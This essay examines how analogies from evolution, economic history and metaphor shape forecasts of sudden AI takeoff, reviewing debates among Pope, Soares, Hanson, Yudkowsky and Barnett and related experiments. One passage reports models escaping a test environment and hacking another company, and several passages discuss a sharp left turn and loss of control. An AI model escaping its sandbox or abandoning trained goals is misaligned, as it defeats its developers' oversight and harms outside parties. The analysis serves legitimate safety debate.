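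Pope allows that a fast takeoff could happen, either because AI speeds up AI research or because it collects new training data for itself much faster than people can. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the human takeoff, and he thinks researchers can study the risks on existing systems. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven advances in capability, and he expects none of the advances to ruin any of the methods. Researchers could test all 88 pairs. Of the two changes, he worries more about AI choosing its own training data, because a model gets most of its values from data and those values could gradually drift away from human ones.

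### Replies to Pope

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's conclusion that forecasters should not cite evolution for anything. It argues that if people had to discard every past case whose mechanism they understood and could not find in AI, they would lose most of their reference classes. But Pope's standard is close to the ordinary one for analogies, in which a difference defeats an inference if it breaks the causal connection behind it. He is right about what would follow if the loss of learning at death fully explains the human takeoff, but it is harder to be sure that it does.

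A reader of Pope's essay questioned its account because humans seem to have made at least two jumps, first when they became far more capable than their close relatives and again when they took up farming and formed complex societies. Pope's account covers the earlier jump, but culture alone can't explain the later one, since people had already had culture for tens of thousands of years. The other cause may have been a general feature of intelligent beings in large groups, which AI could share, or only the warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age, which AI could not share.

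AI also loses some of what it learns, because a model usually forgets a method it picked up during a task unless someone saves notes or uses the work as training data. If developers found a good way for millions of running copies to pool what they learn, AI might get something like the benefit that culture gave humans. The gain could be large enough to matter, but it would probably be much smaller than in Pope's calculation, because companies do not use a billion times as much computing power to run models as to train them.

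In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI, which helps explain why both sides can sound reasonable. Developers can correct a model if it works on short tasks and people check its answers. A system that teaches itself new fields for months without supervision is closer to the human case, since nobody would notice when its goals diverge from what it was trained to do. His overall view is mostly pessimistic.

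### Whether today's models do what their developers intend

The behavior of today's models is relevant to the argument about control, but we cannot learn from it whether a more intelligent species always gains power over others or whether AI's abilities will increase suddenly.

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. This is evidence that a model can get past the limits its developers set. It is weaker evidence for a sharp left turn, in which a model stops following its trained goals as its abilities grow, because a model can also cross a boundary while single-mindedly pursuing the task people gave it. That would be closer to Russell's badly specified objective.

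The pairs Pope listed allow a more direct test, in which researchers pick an alignment method and a capability advance at random and see whether the advance makes the method less effective. Pope expected some interference, but only the kind that ordinary engineering could fix. For example, if researchers gave a model a way to look up documents, the settings they had chosen for training it on human feedback might no longer work well, and they would have to find new ones. He made an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, because researchers may have to redesign those methods when the structure changes.

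Widespread failures in such tests would count against Pope's view. Successes would support it only for advances of the size tested, since Soares also expects alignment methods to keep working until the turn.

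## Whether analogies are evidence, and what the choice of one reveals

Pope and Soares disagree about what we can learn about AI from human evolution. In 2008, on a blog they shared, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the broader question of whether any past event is a good guide to self-improving AI. They later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) ("foom" means very rapid self-improvement). Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's figure to be more than 10%.

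### Inside and outside views

A forecaster taking an inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan and the likely obstacles. To take an outside view, the forecaster picks a reference class of similar past cases and looks at how they turned out. In the 2010 essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had also finished it 1 day before the deadline. They would have predicted better by relying on that experience instead of their plans.

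Hanson applied the outside view to AI in *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008). He argued that people who imagine a takeoff in detail forget how quickly their errors add up, so he relied on past speed-ups in growth instead. He noticed that the first to adopt each new way of growing gained a smaller advantage each time. Britain, where industry began, gained little on the rest of Western Europe. Hanson suggested that ideas now spread more easily and economies depend more on one another, and he concluded that an AI in someone's basement was unlikely to take over the world. A commenter objected that farming and machinery were easy to copy, while a company can keep an AI's code secret on its own server. If so, the trend Hanson relied on could reverse.

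Hanson also offered a single case, that of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of users. Yudkowsky found the comparison with self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought Engelbart's inventions had done too little to help the team make the next ones.

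Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for homework, where each new case comes from the same process as earlier ones, but not where the underlying causes change. In 2008, he would not have bet against Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, for the next few years. But that trend was the work of engineers thinking at human speed. If minds running a million times faster took over, he expected progress to speed up, though he could not say by how much. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which few other analysts had adopted or tested on other events.

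In another 2008 post, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky argued that two things with one property in common need not share any other. His main example has held up badly. He wrote that building a neural network and expecting it to think because brains are also networks of neurons was like using a voodoo doll. He added that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how it would produce intelligence. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, and their developers still cannot fully explain them. Yudkowsky was right that the resemblance to brains proved nothing, since it didn't show how much data or computing power a network would need, but it was a better guide to what would work than his demand for an explanation in advance.

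Hanson denied that any similarity is deep or shallow in itself. If a hammer and a mask have similar colors and textures, that doesn't help anyone estimate the hammer's weight, but it is exactly what matters to someone choosing wall art. He preferred concepts from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had used them on other cases. Yudkowsky answered that people have to think about causes to know which concepts fit. Hanson had said that a hammer's volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry in a toolkit, but a thin ten-foot pin has little of either and would still be awkward to carry.

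By this point the two nearly agreed on the usual test of an analogy, which is whether the shared features are causally connected to the conclusion. They still disagreed about whether the history of growth passes that test.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called the exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis". His essay compares three classes for advanced AI.

| Reference class | Past members | What it suggests |
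|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Religious prophecies | Nothing will happen |
| Speed-ups in growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy grows much faster |
| Changes in how complex things arise | The origin of life, the start of human design | A sudden break that begins in one place |

The first class came from taw, a LessWrong user who gave such beliefs a success rate of 0%. The second is Hanson's, and the third is the one Yudkowsky would choose if he had to pick. Yudkowsky objects that whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI obviously belonged in the class that fits.

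The problem came up again in the comments, over how aliens would treat us. Hanson thought the obvious class was earlier cases of contact. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead use the trend toward more peaceful contact as technology advances, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens.

Averaging the classes does not solve this, because the result depends heavily on the weights, and the historical record does not determine them. Suppose, for illustration, that the classes imply a 0%, 10% and 80% chance of a sudden takeoff that begins in one place. Equal weights give 30%, but putting 80% of the weight on the prophecies (the 0% class) and 10% on each of the others gives 9%.

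The freedom to choose an analogy also makes a good match weaker evidence. Evidence supports a claim only if we would be less likely to find it if the claim were false. History contains so many possible precedents that a person who expects a sudden change could find a sudden one whether or not such a change is coming. A class of precedents is more convincing if someone set the membership rule before looking at the results, as Nuño Sempere tried to do by taking technologies from a Wikipedia list.

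Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with one statistic. In the 2008 debate, he had estimated a 25% to 50% chance that his own series of growth modes would not continue.

### Pictures mistaken for models

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people concerned about AI risk should largely stop relying on analogies. He collected ten examples, including comparisons of AI to aliens, octopuses, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. He accepted that analogies can explain ideas, but he thought they left listeners believing that somebody had a specific, credible model of how future AI will behave, when no such model exists.

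One of his examples compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but maul its owner as an adult. Barnett asked why the animal was not a golden retriever. A carefully raised animal can turn dangerous, like the chimpanzee, or stay friendly, like the dog, but these examples don't show which is more likely for AI.

Barnett also said he expected AI systems to be trained on human data, chosen by customers who want to trust them, and gradually absorbed into society. He said this was a picture and not an argument, but he called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. A critic replied that this was also reasoning by analogy, only less direct.

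Another commenter agreed that analogies are weak evidence and ranked them below both reference classes and models. On this view, analogies and reference classes differ only in degree. A reference class is good to the extent that it is uncontroversial, meaning that an opponent would struggle to name an equally good alternative. A student's past essays easily meet this standard, unlike the origin of life.

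Another reply was that Barnett should judge an analogy only by the point someone uses it to make. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and the fact that fields are not made of string is no objection to the comparison. Future AI will resemble aliens in some ways and domestic animals in others, so either comparison can be helpful or misleading. Barnett partly agreed but complained of a double standard. In his experience, people on forums such as LessWrong objected far more when he compared AI to domestic animals than they would have if he had compared it to aliens, even though nobody has ever met an alien.

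Judging an argument by its point is fair, but it does not address Barnett's worry about what listeners take away. Russell's analogy of a message from space supports only the modest claim that people should prepare, yet a reader may still picture a hostile fleet that lands on a known date.

### Rejecting every precedent

Some people avoid choosing a precedent by saying that none applies. *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026) argues that the case for AI risk depends on this claim. When skeptics point out that people have controlled unwilling populations for millennia, proponents reply that superintelligence will be more capable and more alien. When skeptics point to limits on computing power, proponents reply that a smarter system will find a way around them. AgentMa thinks no observation could count against such replies, and that this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put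 the risk at 1% or at 50%. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, despite full archives, so AgentMa expects armchair predictions about an unprecedented system to do even worse.

Under the Substack version of *But AI is Different*, a commenter called Luci, self-described as an autonomous AI agent, replied that if unprecedented events are so hard to reason about, nobody can be confident that AI belongs with past technologies either. Luci concluded that such wide uncertainty is a reason for caution, because the stakes are asymmetric.

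AgentMa is right about vague appeals to intelligence, but people can check specific differences. Anyone can verify today that a trained model, unlike a bomb, can be copied. Evidence can also bear on the dispute about self-improvement. AgentMa wrote in May 2026 that current systems showed no self-improvement. METR later found a speed-up at Anthropic and tentatively credited it mostly to AI. That falls well short of an AI improving itself unaided, but observations like it should change both sides' views.

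### What analogies do to decisions

The best-known evidence that analogies affect major decisions comes from the Vietnam War. *Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, examines the decisions President Johnson and his advisers made in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Khong found that officials drew historical parallels, especially with the Korean War, in private as well as in speeches. This counts against the skeptics' suspicion that leaders choose a policy first and then look for a parallel to sell it. The Korean analogy could explain both why they intervened and why they rejected the harshest bombing plans, whereas a wish to look tough could explain only the intervention. China had entered the Korean War in 1950 as American troops approached its border, so officials had reason to fear that heavier bombing would bring it into Vietnam.

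George Ball, the undersecretary of state, disputed the parallel, pointing out that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion. He preferred to compare the American position to that of the French, who had lost their war in Vietnam in 1954. His colleagues picked out the differences between France and the United States but were less critical of the Korean parallel, a double standard much like the one Barnett complained of. Ball was right about the outcome, but one success does not prove that he was good at choosing analogies.

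Psychologists have tested smaller effects in experiments. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Readers were more likely to want tougher enforcement when the text called crime a beast, and more likely to want social reform when it called crime a virus.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments, which included a version of the text without either metaphor, and found that the metaphors had no effect. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, reported that opinion on crime had shifted but that the metaphors still made a difference.

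The entry *Metaphors We Think With* in FORRT's catalog of replications lists only one replication of the 2011 study, a successful German-language one from 2016. It leaves out the experiments by Steen and colleagues, so the full record is more mixed. The effect may well be real, but it seems fragile.

Writers on AI policy often assume such effects. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) gives the example of the AI "race", a metaphor that emphasizes speed and may lead governments to neglect safety. Stone also warns that scholars can make misleading claims about the effects of political metaphors when they carelessly borrow experimental results from other fields.

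The closest experiment on AI tested human-like wording, which is related to analogy but distinct from it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analyzed responses from 718 Americans who had read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the versions used wording that made the software sound human. The combined results favored little or no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the remaining one.

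Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including a passage that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results did not show whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI. The articles also contained explicit warnings, so the nuclear comparison may not have contributed to the change.

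Ordinary people's metaphors are mostly less dramatic. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) sorted the metaphors from their survey of Americans into 20 main groups. The largest were tool and brain, at 10% each, and search engine, at 9%. God made up 1% and thief 0.5%. No group resembled a chain reaction or an asteroid, though the researchers asked people how AI works, not how more advanced AI will arrive.

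Demographics, AI use and the date of the survey explained 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI. The metaphor groups explained another 3 percentage points, and how warm, competent and human the metaphors sounded explained 6 more. These are only correlations, so people may trust AI because they think of it as a friend, or call it a friend because they already trust it.

### Whether the analogy or the expectation comes first

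The same doubt applies to analogies for superintelligence. Comparing it to a threshold or an arrival from outside implies sudden change, while comparing it to electricity suggests gradual change. Someone who compares it to a chain reaction might expect a sudden takeoff because of the analogy, or might have chosen the analogy because they already expected one.

Most of these analogies can also support the opposite expectation about timing.

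| Analogy | Usual lesson | Opposite lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Black hole | A sharp break | Altman: we have crossed the horizon, and change comes bit by bit |
| Chain reaction | Runaway growth | Below the threshold, the reaction fades out |
| Outsiders | A landing on a particular day | Harari: AI "immigrants" keep arriving by the million |
| Electricity | Decades of gradual change | Factory productivity surged in the 1920s after decades of slower growth |
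| Human evolution | A small change in the brain had huge effects | Christiano: AI developers select for usefulness, so expect steadier progress |

People who use the same analogy disagree more than they would if it alone determined their forecasts. This suggests that professional writers on AI often start with a forecast, or at least with an argument that doesn't depend on the analogy.

The order of the 2008 posts is consistent with this. Hanson attributed a figure above 10% to Yudkowsky before Yudkowsky published his essay on Fermi's reactor, and Yudkowsky credited the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good. But the dates are weak evidence, because Yudkowsky may have had reactors in mind for years.

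Some critics explain a view by the motives of the people who hold it. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, a wish the critic shares. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The opposing view could be explained in a similar way, since some people enjoy the thought of living just before a singularity.

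An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give everyone the same facts about AI, add a comparison to a chain reaction for half the readers and to electricity for the rest, and ask whether they expect AI to jump ten years ahead of trend. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other said yes, the analogy would have changed some minds. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, they would need nearly 400 people in each group, about twice as many as read each of the main texts in the study by Hou and colleagues. Expectations could also affect which analogy people choose, so a second experiment could show people evidence of sudden or steady progress and then let them pick an analogy.

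Surveys could also help if they followed the same people over time. Cheng and colleagues recruited about 1,000 people each month, so they could track the popularity of metaphors but couldn't tell whether a person's metaphor or level of trust changed first.

Experts are harder to study this way because most have already heard the analogies and formed a view. Khong's method may suit them better, since he looked for choices that the analogy could explain and a general attitude could not. Someone who reasons from the chain reaction should expect each addition of chips and staff to speed up progress more than the last as the threshold approaches, just as each new layer of Fermi's pile raised the radiation by more than the one before. That person should also want laboratories to measure the feedback loop. Someone who merely expects a sudden takeoff and likes the image has no particular reason to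 hold either view.

How people respond when their analogy fails can also show what their forecast rests on. If someone expects AI to bring slow change because electricity did, evidence that AI can remove the bottlenecks that slowed factories' adoption of electricity should make them expect faster change. Someone who keeps the same forecast and switches to another slow technology was probably relying on something else, which may be a good argument. Narayanan's forecast, for instance, rests on his account of how technologies spread, and electricity is one illustration of it. An objection to that account would therefore matter more than an objection that AI is unlike an electric motor.
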